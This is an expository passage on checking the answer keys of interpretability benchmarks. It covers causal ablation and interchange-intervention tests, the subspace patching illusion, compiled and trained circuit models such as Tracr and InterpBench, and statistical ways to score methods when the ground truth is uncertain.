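The next check is to list simple properties of the inputs, such as length, counts and positions, and fit a small decision tree that predicts the label from them. If the tree is nearly as accurate as the network, its rule could also explain the network's accuracy. This check would have found average degree in the graph datasets. The builder then needs inputs for which the intended rule and the tree's rule predict different labels.

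Sutter and colleagues used a task that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) also studied. A language model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John reached the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier research concluded that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, finds the repeated name and predicts the other one. Predicting the first name also gives "Mary" here, but it fails when the sentence starts with "When John and Mary", so the standard test set includes both orders.

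The rival rule "predict whichever name is not the most recent" fits both orders. The two rules give different answers for "John was thirsty when John and Mary reached the shop. He gave a drink to". The listed rule predicts Mary, who appears once, and the rival predicts John, because Mary is the most recent name.

If the network follows the rival on such inputs, that is evidence against the key. Mixed results are too, since a network may use different rules for different inputs. Nanda and colleagues found a hint of this in OthelloGPT, which from about the middle of the game often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Yet editing the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, where it cut the average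 number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The board key is therefore correct for those positions but may be incomplete. Builders should run this check separately on different kinds of input.

The check covers only rules that someone has thought of, or that the chosen properties can express. Inputs built to separate two rules may be so unusual that the network behaves differently on them than it does on ordinary inputs.

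### 3. Test whether the network uses each listed feature

A probe can read a property perfectly from activations that have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues give an example with three hidden numbers. For an input x, the network computes

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

A probe can read x from h₁, but changing h₁ does nothing because its weight is zero. The same thing can happen in a real language model. In GPT-2 Small, each hidden layer of the kind Makelov and colleagues studied turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so the activations can change along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the layer's output.

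Each listed feature therefore needs a causal test. The simplest test is to remove the feature and compare the damage with that from a matched control. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, ran this test on neurons that seemed to detect particular disc patterns. For each square, they chose two patterns that each make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions where only that pattern held with positions where only the other did.

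For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the target positions and 0.76% of the control positions. The average drop was 0.062 in the target positions and 0.031 in the controls. The neurons therefore matter more for the patterns they seem to detect. But the move kept at least 1% of its probability in over 90% of the target positions, and Singh and colleagues conclude that their analysis is missing other mechanisms. An answer key made from these neurons would be right about many of its entries but leave out part of the computation.

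A feature fails the test if removing it does no more damage than removing the control. Failure is strong evidence against the feature's entry in the answer key, but not proof, because another part of the network may compensate when the feature is removed. A feature the network doesn't use can also pass, because removing it can produce activations or inputs unlike those in training, and that alone may change the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduce this problem by including pictures of birds with missing parts, such as wings, in the training data.

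The answer key also depends on which change to the input defines importance. In their test on tables of numbers, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's importance as the change in output when its value falls by 0.01. An explainer called Gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change, scored 0.980 for similarity to this key, while Integrated Gradients, with zero as its baseline, scored 0.642. Gradient does almost the same calculation as the key, so its lead mostly reflects the definition of importance. Integrated Gradients might have scored higher than Gradient against a key based on setting each feature to zero.

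### How an interchange intervention works

Removing a feature can show that it affects the model's output, but not that it represents the variable named in the answer key. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, tests whether it does by copying activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind this method.

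Sutter and colleagues use a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. Suppose the key says that the network first computes L (whether the first pair matches) and R (whether the second pair matches), then answers "yes" if L and R are equal. The test of L goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as D E F F, and record the activations at the place that supposedly holds L. Here L is false and R is true, so the answer is "no".
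2. Choose a base input, such as A A B C. Here L is true and R is false, so the answer is again "no".
3. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. L is now false, from the source, and R is false, from the base, so the algorithm answers "yes".
5. Check whether the network also answers "yes", then repeat with many pairs of inputs. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy.

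This pair is a good test because "yes" is the wrong answer for both original inputs, so the network can't produce it just by copying the source's answer.

Pairs where L has the same value in both inputs are less useful. The swap shouldn't change the answer, so a place that has nothing to do with L also passes. If 80% of the pairs are like this, an irrelevant place scores 80%. Builders should report accuracy separately for the pairs where the answer should change.

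The variable may lie along a direction instead of in particular neurons. Distributed alignment search looks for that direction by learning a rotation of the activations, so that swapping a few of the rotated numbers produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. This makes the test more flexible, but it also lets the search find a direction that passes the test for the wrong reason.

### The subspace patching illusion

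Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when the swap affects a single direction v of length 1. If the source's activation has a component p_source along v, and the base's has p_base, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_base + (p_source − p_base)·v

In their three-number network, h₁ follows the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. They call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only h₃ seems to carry the input to the output. If v points halfway between h₁ and h₂, the base input is 2 and the source input is 6, then the activations are (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6), and patching along v gives (4, 2, 2). The output is 2·2 + 2 = 6, the same as for the source input. The patch picked up the difference between the inputs from h₁ and changed the output through h₂, while h₃ stayed at 2.

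They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when they used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in one hidden layer that encodes which name comes first. Patching along the direction it found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, reduced the preference by 140.7% on average, enough to reverse it. After a similar removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

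Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply in 2024. They argued that even an intuitive, desirable explanation can count as an illusion under this definition. The three-number network shows what they mean. Describe the same activations with three other perpendicular directions:

- (1, 1, 0), the supposedly illusory one
- (1, −1, 2), which varies with the input but has no effect on the output
- (1, −1, −1), which is always zero on real inputs but would affect the output

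In this description, (1, 1, 0) carries the whole signal. The direction of h₃ is now the mixture, because subtracting the third vector from the second gives (0, 0, 3). The network's behaviour doesn't favour either description.

Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network and say they use its labels only for illustration. They argue that a similar change of description in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as a hidden layer and the residual stream. They also had an independent reason for doubt, because earlier work had found no significant contribution from that hidden layer.

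I find the reply convincing about the definition but less convincing about the GPT-2 result, where the whole-layer patch gives separate evidence. A builder who finds a feature with distributed alignment search should therefore also patch the whole component, and repeat the feature patch without the disconnected part. If the effect depends on that part, the feature needs support from another experiment before it goes into the answer key.

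### When the mapping can fit almost anything

Distributed alignment search normally uses only rotations and reflections to map a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves the task.

The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, and that different inputs always produce different activations. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. Lastly, it assumes that the network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps and that it solves the task.

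If every input produces a distinct activation, a powerful enough mapping can identify the input from its activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can produce whichever activation makes the network give the required answer, so the network is credited with a computation that the mapping performs.

The proof shows only that such a mapping exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings and scored them on held-out inputs:

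| Mapping | What it assumes | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (swap chosen neurons) | each variable has its own neurons | generally the lowest accuracy |
| Linear (rotate or reflect, then swap) | each variable lies along its own directions | near-perfect on the name task only once the language model was fully trained |
| Nonlinear (a reversible neural network) | a variable can have any form | near-perfect on the name task even for untrained language models |

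The name results in the last two rows come from Pythia-410M, with the largest nonlinear mapping tried on that model. On the task with four items, a nonlinear mapping also scored above 80% on an untrained network. One algorithm scored only about 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear mapping was too small for it, so "any algorithm" describes the theorem better than current practice.

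Restricting the mapping to neurons or directions makes the test informative again, provided the network stores its variables that way. In OthelloGPT, linear probes failed, which exposed the problem with the black-and-white key. But if a network stored a variable nonlinearly, the restricted test would wrongly reject a correct key, so the builder has to state the assumption along with the result.

Choosing the layer and the number of directions before the search also makes an accidental fit less likely, although the builder then has to know roughly where the variable is. Fitting the same mapping to an untrained network shows how much of the accuracy can come from the mapping itself, assuming that training produced the algorithm. For the nonlinear mapping on Pythia-410M, accuracy is about the same on trained and untrained networks, so its high accuracy is not evidence for the key.

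### 4. Test whether the listed direction is the only one

A feature can pass its causal test and still have a second copy elsewhere in the activations. A method that reports the second copy would be correct but score lower.

You can look for a second copy of a feature by training a probe, removing its directions from the activations, and training a new probe on what is left. If the new probe still predicts the feature well, the answer key lists only one of several ways to read it.

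Singh and colleagues did this with OthelloGPT. For each square, they trained a linear probe to tell "mine", "yours" and "empty" apart from the activations after layer 5. A linear probe for three states depends on two directions, the differences between the directions for the states. The probes were 99.4% accurate on new games. After they zeroed the activations' components along both directions, newly trained probes were only 33% accurate, the same as random guessing. They conclude that the representation is unique.

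The drop is very large, but 33% is surprisingly low. Nanda and colleagues report that always guessing the most likely state for each square and move is right 61.8% of the time, so a probe that had learned only those frequencies should score above 33%. Their own probes scored only 34–37% on an untrained network. One possible reason is that these probes multiply the activations by weights without adding a constant, which makes it hard to learn that one state is more common than another. Anyone repeating the test should add the constant and compare the probe's accuracy with that of the most-likely-state guess.

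The test can also miss exact copies. Suppose a network stores m twice, so the activation is (m, m). A probe will usually give both numbers equal weight and point along (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0), and the new probe finds nothing. Yet one later component might read only the first number and another only the second. A method that reported just the first number would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the listed direction and would fail a strict benchmark. To find such copies, the builder has to change each number separately and see which later components respond.

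A linear probe can't find a nonlinear copy either, and Singh and colleagues tested only one layer. The result also doesn't distinguish between two descriptions of the same directions, such as separate directions for each square and the factored form that Lee and colleagues proposed.

### 5. Score controls whose quality is known

Controls test the scoring as well as the answer key. Running a method on an untrained network shows how much of its score comes from the input, the architecture or the method itself. For a fine-tuned language model, the base model is the equivalent control. If a method "finds" a planted behaviour equally well in the base model, its success on the fine-tuned model is little evidence that it can detect that behaviour.

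*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses three artificial explanations of graph networks. Truth gives high importance to the links in the answer key, Inverse reverses those weights, and Random assigns weights at random. If the key is correct, any sensible score should rank Truth first and Inverse last.

Faithfulness, a popular score, failed this test. It measures how much the prediction changes when only the part of the graph that the explanation marks as important is kept. Inverse had by far the best faithfulness on a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, and Random had the best on BA2Motif, the dataset of rings and houses.

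These results could mean that the keys are wrong or that the score is. A small piece of a graph looks unlike anything in the training data, and this alone may change the network's prediction. Amara and colleagues therefore removed the most important links instead, trained the network further on the reduced graphs and measured its new accuracy. They validated this method on a dataset in which each graph contains either a house or a grid. Accuracy fell for all three explanations before the further training. After it, accuracy dropped sharply for Truth once 10% of the links were gone, dropped later for Random and did not drop for Inverse.

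If Inverse still does more damage than Truth after retraining, the key is probably wrong. The reverse result supports the key less than it seems to, because on most of the datasets with a key, removing random links hurt accuracy about as much as removing the listed ones. Amara and colleagues suggest this happens because random choices include a few listed links and because informative links are strongly correlated.

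Another problem with retraining is that it measures which links a network could use, not which ones the original network used. In BA2Motif, graphs with a ring have 25 links and graphs with a house have 26. Removing the whole motif takes five links from the first and six from the second, leaving 20 in both. The accuracy of a network that only counts links would then fall to chance, and the motif key would pass the check even though the network never used the house's shape.

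The last control is an oracle, a fake method that returns the answer key. If it doesn't get the top score, the scoring is faulty, as with the SAE oracle on Spurious Correlation Removal. An oracle can't expose a wrong key when the score compares outputs with the key, because it gets the top score whether or not the key is right.

### 6. Repeat across seeds and architectures

Two networks trained on the same data can learn different rules, as the graph networks with equal accuracy seem to have done. A benchmark builder should therefore train several copies from different random starting points, preferably with more than one architecture, and repeat the causal tests on each. If the behaviour was planted, the builder should repeat the fine-tuning and check that each copy shows the behaviour at a similar rate, so that the copies are comparable.

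If a listed feature passes in some networks and fails in others, the key doesn't hold for every network trained on the task. The builder can write a separate key for each network or keep only the networks where the feature passed.

A handful of copies can easily miss an uncommon rule. If a share r of trained networks learn it, the chance that none of n copies does is

(1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.2, five copies miss the rule 33% of the time, and it takes 14 to bring this below 5%.

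Some of the variation may come from the test rather than the network, because distributed alignment search also starts from random values. Sutter and colleagues ran it with ten random seeds in their main experiment. Repeating the search on one fixed network shows how much the result varies because of the search alone.

Agreement across copies also doesn't prove the key right. If the task favours a form or rule other than the key's, every copy may differ from the key in the same way. A hundred OthelloGPTs could all have stored the board's pieces as "mine" and "yours", and a key that used "black" and "white" would have been wrong for all of them.

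### 7. Inspect items where different methods agree against the key

The final check is to run a few strong methods and collect the unlisted features they all report and the listed features they all miss. This check uses the methods only to choose which features to inspect.

In the earlier 100-feature example, an unlisted feature had a 7.5% chance of being real. Suppose two methods each report 80% of real features and 5% of absent ones. If one of them reports an unlisted feature, the chance that it is real rises to

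(0.075 × 0.80) / (0.075 × 0.80 + 0.925 × 0.05) ≈ 0.56

If both report it and their errors are independent, the chance is about 95%. Two misses reduce a listed feature's chance of being real from 70% to about 9%.

These figures depend on the methods making different mistakes. If they always make the same ones, the second report adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.56. Two SAEs trained on the same activations are likely to share errors, as are two probes trained on the builder's labels. An SAE and a method that changes the inputs make a better pair.

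Even when the methods agree with each other, each item needs a causal test before the builder changes the key. Adding features just because the methods report them would reward those methods for their shared errors. The builder should also inspect some items on which the methods agree with the key, because a feature that every current method misses would otherwise go unnoticed, like the unflagged label errors in ImageNet.

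### From symptom to likely fault

A surprising score alone doesn't show whether the method or the answer key is wrong, but the experiments above can help determine which.

| Symptom | Suspect the method or the score if | Suspect the key if |
|---|---|---|
| One method misses a listed feature that others find | swapping the feature changes the output as the key predicts | the swap has no effect, and the other methods share the key's labels or assumptions |
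| Every method misses a listed feature | the feature passes its causal test | removing it does no more damage than a control, and the builder finds no backup or second copy |
| Different methods report the same unlisted feature | they also report it on an untrained network | removing it does more damage than a control |
| A method points to a different rule | the network follows the listed rule where the two disagree | the network follows the other rule |
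| A method reports a different direction for a listed feature | swaps along its direction have no effect, or work only because of a disconnected part | swaps along both directions work, or a new probe still reads the feature after the listed direction is gone |
| A method's score varies between equally accurate networks | the listed features pass their causal tests in every network | they pass in some networks and fail in others |
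| Inverted explanations beat the key on a removal score | the order corrects itself after retraining | the order stays the same after retraining |
| A nonlinear mapping fits the listed algorithm, but a linear one doesn't | the nonlinear mapping fits an untrained network equally well, so its success is no evidence for the key | a linear mapping does fit once the builder relabels the variables |

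## Building and scoring benchmarks so that errors do less harm

Even after careful checks, an answer key will probably contain some errors. A builder can limit the damage by constructing the model organism so that fewer errors are possible, and by scoring interpretability methods so that a few wrong entries don't decide the result.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr takes a program written in RASP, a small language designed around what transformers can compute. One example in *Tracr* works out, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler turns such a program into a network in six steps:

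1. It draws the program as a graph. Here the letters feed a variable that is 1 for each "x" and 0 otherwise, and that variable feeds the running fraction.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation into a block of weights. An operation on one position becomes an MLP, a layer that handles each position separately. An operation that combines positions becomes an attention head.
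4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each variable is ready before another block needs it.
5. It reserves separate, perpendicular directions in the residual stream for each variable and joins the blocks together.
6. It writes out the final weight matrices.

The finished network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input and the other two hold the two variables. The builder knows where each variable is stored, and the network was never trained, so it could not have learned a different rule.

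Compiled networks provide this certainty but are less realistic than trained ones. Their weights are mostly zeros, and they store each variable along its own coordinates, where it can be read directly from the activations. This gives methods that assume features line up with individual neurons an advantage they may not have on other networks, though rotating the activations would remove it. A more fundamental limit is that RASP programs return one definite answer, while language models return probabilities, and parts of their circuits only make some words more or less likely.

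The Tracr team tried to make the networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original marks a number's target position by switching on one of several coordinates, whereas the compressed network seems to store the position as a single quantity. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly.

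### Training a network to follow a circuit

InterpBench gives up some certainty in exchange for more natural weights. Gupta and colleagues start from a compiled network and train an ordinary transformer to imitate its circuit. They match each attention head and MLP in the circuit to a component of the new network, which also has spare components that belong to no part of the circuit. Training combines three penalties:

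- The behaviour penalty applies when the network gives a wrong answer in an ordinary run.
- The interchange penalty applies when the researchers swap a circuit component's activations between two inputs and the output differs from the compiled network's output after the same swap.
- The strictness penalty applies when they swap a component outside the circuit and the network no longer gives the correct answer for the original input.

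The first two penalties can miss components outside the circuit whose effects cancel. Suppose one circuit component should compute 3x + 2, and two outside components add x and −x. Swapping the circuit component from input b to input s gives 3s + 2 + b − b = 3s + 2, which is correct. The strictness penalty catches the problem because it also tests swaps outside the circuit. Swapping only the first outside component should leave the output at 3b + 2, but it gives 3b + 2 + s − b, which is wrong whenever s and b differ.

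Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed every such test on the validation data. On test data, most components outside the circuit had no effect when swapped, and none changed more than 9% of outputs. Replacing their activations with an average gave similar results, but setting them to zero gave different ones. In one task, zeroing the typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs.

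One explanation is that the strictness penalty allows components outside the circuit to make constant contributions. A component that adds 5 on every input still adds 5 after a swap, but adds nothing when set to zero. Most of the outside components with large effects had outputs that varied little, although a few remain unexplained. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. In one task, at least one component inside the circuit had no measurable effect when swapped, so a method could lose marks for leaving it out.

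Faithfulness scores a proposed circuit by replacing the signals outside it and checking how closely the output matches the full network's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of replacement can affect a ranking. They altered known circuits without changing their size, then checked whether the original or the altered version agreed better with the full network's answers on new inputs. On one InterpBench task, faithfulness scored the worse version higher in 71.7% of comparisons when signals were replaced with zeros, and in 1.1% when they were replaced with signals from other inputs.

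The standard for the better circuit also relies on signals taken from other inputs, so the 71.7% partly reflects disagreement between two kinds of replacement. Even when both scores used the same kind, the worse of two altered circuits got the better faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task. Switching to faithfulness therefore isn't enough to solve the problem of wrong answer keys.

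Geng and colleagues also had to convert InterpBench's ground truth from a list of components to a list of the connections between them, which is what many methods return. Copying only the connections drawn in the circuit can leave out contributions the components make in practice, so the team kept every outgoing connection of each listed component and checked that the outputs still matched.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) extended the key to cover what each component does. They labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench networks by tracing each one back to the variable it implements in the original program. These labels are less certain than the list of components. Swaps can confirm that a component carries a variable, but the component may compute or store that variable differently from the program,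 as the compressed sorting network did.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a stricter way to build transformers, with circuits small enough to be checked by a solver, a program that settles logical claims. The solver can either confirm that a circuit makes the same decision as a reference program on every input in a declared domain or return a counterexample. This is stronger than passing a sample of tests, but the researchers aim only to verify narrow claims about circuits, not whole language models.

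### How far to rely on constructed models

Researchers disagree about how far to trust constructed models. Supporters argue that making a model organism realistic enough is a manageable problem that repeated attempts could solve. Sceptics agree that known answers are valuable, but argue that nobody can be sure a realistically trained network learned the intended algorithm, and that forcing the algorithm on it may make the training or the algorithm unrealistic. They conclude that researchers can't safely optimise for scores on such a benchmark as they might on a test of general knowledge.

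Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning a method that can't find accurate circuits there won't find them in leading language models. *Tracr* more cautiously treats success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, but acknowledges that some methods may depend on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack.

InterpBench's results may partly reflect how its networks were built. Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, with several gradient-based methods. ACDC clearly beat one of these, Subnetwork Probing, although earlier comparisons on other circuits had found little difference. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because training had continued until every test passed, and this may have contributed to ACDC's lead. Small gradients can't fully explain the result, because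 a method that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC.

Ordinary models whose circuits researchers worked out by hand avoid this artificial training, but their answer keys are less reliable. Gupta and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, some unlisted components had larger effects than some listed ones. Swapping the first layer's MLP changed 99.9% of outputs, but the key doesn't list it because the original researchers hadn't studied it.

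Constructed models are a reasonable test despite their flaws, but a ranking of interpretability methods is more trustworthy if it holds across models built in different ways. This also applies to language models with planted behaviours, because results on them vary widely with the training method.

### Only disputed items can separate two methods

Whatever the source of a key, disputed items alone determine the gap between two methods' true positives:

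B's true positives − A's true positives = (real features only B reports) − (real features only A reports)

In the 100-feature example, suppose that A's 12 correct entries in the key are all among B's 13, and that the methods have no false report in common. They then disagree about 16 items:

| Reported by | In the key? | In the model? | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | yes | yes | 1 |
| B only | yes | no | 6 |
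| B only | no | no | 1 |
| A only | no | yes | 6 |
| A only | no | no | 2 |

B leads by 7 on the key because only B reports the seven listed items. Each wrong label among the disputed items can reduce that lead by one, so seven errors would produce a tie and eight would put A ahead. Testing all 16 items causally would reveal 12 errors and put A ahead by 5, which matches the true counts of 18 for A and 13 for B.

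Not every disputed item threatens the leader. B's lead can shrink only if a listed item that B alone reports turns out to be absent, or if an unlisted item that A alone reports turns out to be real. A ranking is therefore safe when

lead > number of unchecked items that could reduce it

B's lead of 7 isn't safe, because 15 such items could each reduce it by one. The builder can test them one at a time and update the lead after each. Once eight have proved wrong, A leads by one, and only the unlisted item that B alone reports could still help B. Testing that item settles the order. This takes 9 to 12 tests, depending on when the errors turn up. Finding the exact size of A's lead takes all 16. Causal tests can also be wrong, but four wrong results would not overturn a lead of 5.

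When hundreds of items are disputed, the builder can test a random sample of them. Suppose B leads A by 40 items, 200 items are disputed, and 15 of 50 sampled items are wrong, all in B's favour. That suggests about 60 errors in total, which would put A ahead by 20. But the 95% margin of error is about 22 either way, so B could still be ahead.

The rule applies to recall, and to precision and F1 when both methods report the same number of features. If the lists differ in length, the shared items can change which method has the higher precision, so the builder has to test some of them as well. Suppose method G reports ten features, and method H reports the same ten plus ten more, four of which are real. If all ten shared features are real, G's precision is 1.00 and H's is 0.70. If only two are real, G's is 0.20 and H's is 0.30.

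Medical researchers face a similar limit. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that they usually confirm the disease only in people with at least one positive result, so they don't know how many cases every test missed and can't calculate each test's recall. They can still calculate the ratio of two tests' recalls, because the unknown total number of cases cancels. For A and B the ratio is 18/13 ≈ 1.4, however many real features both methods missed.

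### Scoring against several admissible keys

Sometimes the builder's experiments leave more than one key standing. In the graph datasets that plant a "house", the admissible keys might be the whole house, the triangle and the square. The table scores three explainers with Agarwal and colleagues' measure of overlap:

| Explainer returns | House key | Triangle key | Square key | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
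| The whole house | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60–1.00 |
| The triangle | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40–1.00 |
| The house and one stray node | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50–0.83 |

The first explainer beats the third under every key, even though their ranges overlap. It beats the second under two keys and loses to it under the other, so the benchmark shouldn't rank those two. Builders should therefore report the difference between each pair of methods under each key, as well as the ranges. Scoring each explainer only by the key it matches best would give the first two perfect scores and hide the fact that their order depends on the key.

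The builder needs to fix the list of keys before scoring, or anyone could add a key that suits a favourite method.

### Confidence marks and unexpected findings

A benchmark builder can label each entry with the evidence for it and an estimated probability that it is real. An entry that has passed a causal test might get 0.95, while one taken from the rule that generated the data might get 0.7. The sum of the probabilities of the entries a method reports is its expected number of true positives.

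The marks help only if they reflect evidence about individual items. If the builder of the 100-feature benchmark knew only the average rates, every listed item would get 0.7 and every unlisted one 0.075. B would still lead, by 4.4 expected true positives instead of 7. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of that lead would be about 1.4, so it would look secure. If causal tests then raised the marks of the six omitted features to 0.9 and lowered those of the six false entries to 0.1, A would lead by 4.2.

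Another safeguard is to check whether unexpected findings are real before counting them as errors. Method A reports eight features that the key omits, and six are real. Crediting them raises A's count from 12 to 18, but method B still has 19 because its count includes six false entries in the key. The builder therefore also has to test the listed features that a method leaves out. Reviewing only the points where a favoured method disagrees with the key isn't enough, because it can turn that method's errors into successes but never finds the mistakes that the method and the key share.

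Judges that score written descriptions can also be wrong. Khan and colleagues used two language models as judges and kept the lower score, because they considered it worse to credit a false explanation than to undervalue an incomplete one. If each judge independently accepted 10% of false descriptions and rejected 10% of correct ones, requiring both to accept would reduce false acceptances to 1% but raise false rejections to 19%. That is reasonable for ordinary scoring, but one favourable judge should be enough to justify a causal test of an unexpected finding.

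Khan and colleagues also compared the lower scores with scores given by two people who didn't know which agent had written each description. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions.

### Estimating accuracy without a trusted key

Statisticians have methods for estimating how accurate several tests are when none of them is a trusted reference. Walter and Irwig explain that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the estimated error rates of the other clinicians. The same can happen when a benchmark treats its builder's answers as always right.

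Latent-class models treat the truth about each item as unknown. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed one for combining several records of patients' answers. Applied to a benchmark, it would work as follows:

1. Start with a rough guess about which candidates are real, such as a majority vote among the methods.
2. Use the guess to estimate how often each method reports real and absent features.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each candidate is real.
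4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that a candidate is real is proportional to

(share of candidates that are real) × (product, over all methods, of the chance of that method's verdict if the candidate is real)

The model works the same way whether the verdicts come from people or programs. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) uses it to combine and assess predictive models.

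Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. Let Se be a test's sensitivity, Sp its specificity, and p the share of a population with the disease. The chance that both tests are positive is

Se₁·Se₂·p + (1 − Sp₁)·(1 − Sp₂)·(1 − p)

There are similar expressions for the other three combinations of results. The four chances add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent figures. One population isn't enough, because it gives three figures for five unknowns. A second population adds three more figures but only one more unknown, because the tests' four accuracy rates are the same in both, so there are then six figures for six unknowns.

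The method assumes that the disease rate differs between the two populations, that each test is equally accurate in both, and that the tests' errors are independent once the true disease status is known (*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*).

A benchmark builder might use listed and unlisted candidates as the two populations, since more of the listed ones should be real. Fitting the model to A and B in the 100-feature example, with the overlaps given above, produces roughly these estimates:

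| Quantity | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed features that are real | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Share of unlisted features that are real | 0 | 0.075 |
| A's sensitivity | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| B's sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The model rates the faulty key and the worse method highly because it wrongly assumes that B is equally accurate in both groups. B's accuracy differs between the groups because B shares the key's mistakes, and this difference can't be detected from the counts. The independence assumption isn't the cause, since A's and B's errors are almost independent of each other.

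Methods can also share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons: tests may measure the same thing, or they may all do worse on mild cases. In *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, researchers added terms for the correlation between two antibody tests because both measured the same biological process. Two SAEs trained on the same activations need the same treatment. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* points out that if all the tests' errors are positively correlated and the model ignores this, it overestimates their accuracy. The paper adds that with more than three tests, researchers can check whether including correlations improves the fit.

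A model called GLAD addresses the problem of hard cases by giving each item its own difficulty. In the form given in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the chance of a correct label is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β is higher for easier items. With an ability of 2, an annotator is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1 and 55% of the time when β = 0.1. This helps when every method struggles with faint features, but not when two methods share a false assumption.

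These models also assume that each item has one true label. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), the Dawid–Skene model therefore treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence. If one explainer returns the triangle and three return the whole house, the model will tend to rate the first explainer as inaccurate, even if both answers are acceptable. So it is safer to use latent-class estimates to choose which items need a causal test than to replace the answer key with them.

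### Scoring by control over a task

A benchmark can also test whether a method's features let someone control the model, without requiring the method to find particular features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tests SAEs on GPT-2 Small this way, again using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. It describes each sentence by three attributes: the name the model should predict, the repeated name and the order of the two names.

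For comparison, they built a dictionary of features from these labels. The feature for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation on sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences:

u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − overall average activation

A sentence's activation is approximately the overall average plus the three features that apply to that sentence. The edit meant to change the answer from John to Mary adds u(Mary) − u(John) to the activation.

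They then tested this dictionary and the SAEs in three ways. The first test replaces activations with their reconstructions and checks whether the model can still do the task. The second removes the reconstructed part and checks whether performance falls. The third edits one attribute, such as the answer, and compares the resulting prediction with the one the model makes when given activations from a sentence that really has that attribute.

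In the third test, an algorithm looks for a small number of latents to remove or add so that the activation gets as close as possible to the target. An SAE with two latents that represent Mary in different contexts can therefore do as well as one with a single general latent for "the answer is Mary".

This freedom leaves a loophole for an SAE that doesn't separate the attributes at all. With a separate latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, it could make any edit by exchanging one latent for another. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes, since a good edit makes the right change while removing little else.

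Standard SAEs trained on these sentences did well on the first two tests but poorly on editing. TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, another recent design, came close to the labelled dictionary on editing. SAEs trained on general web text did worse than those trained on the task. A control SAE whose output directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse at editing than the trained ones, so this test detects at least some of what training adds.

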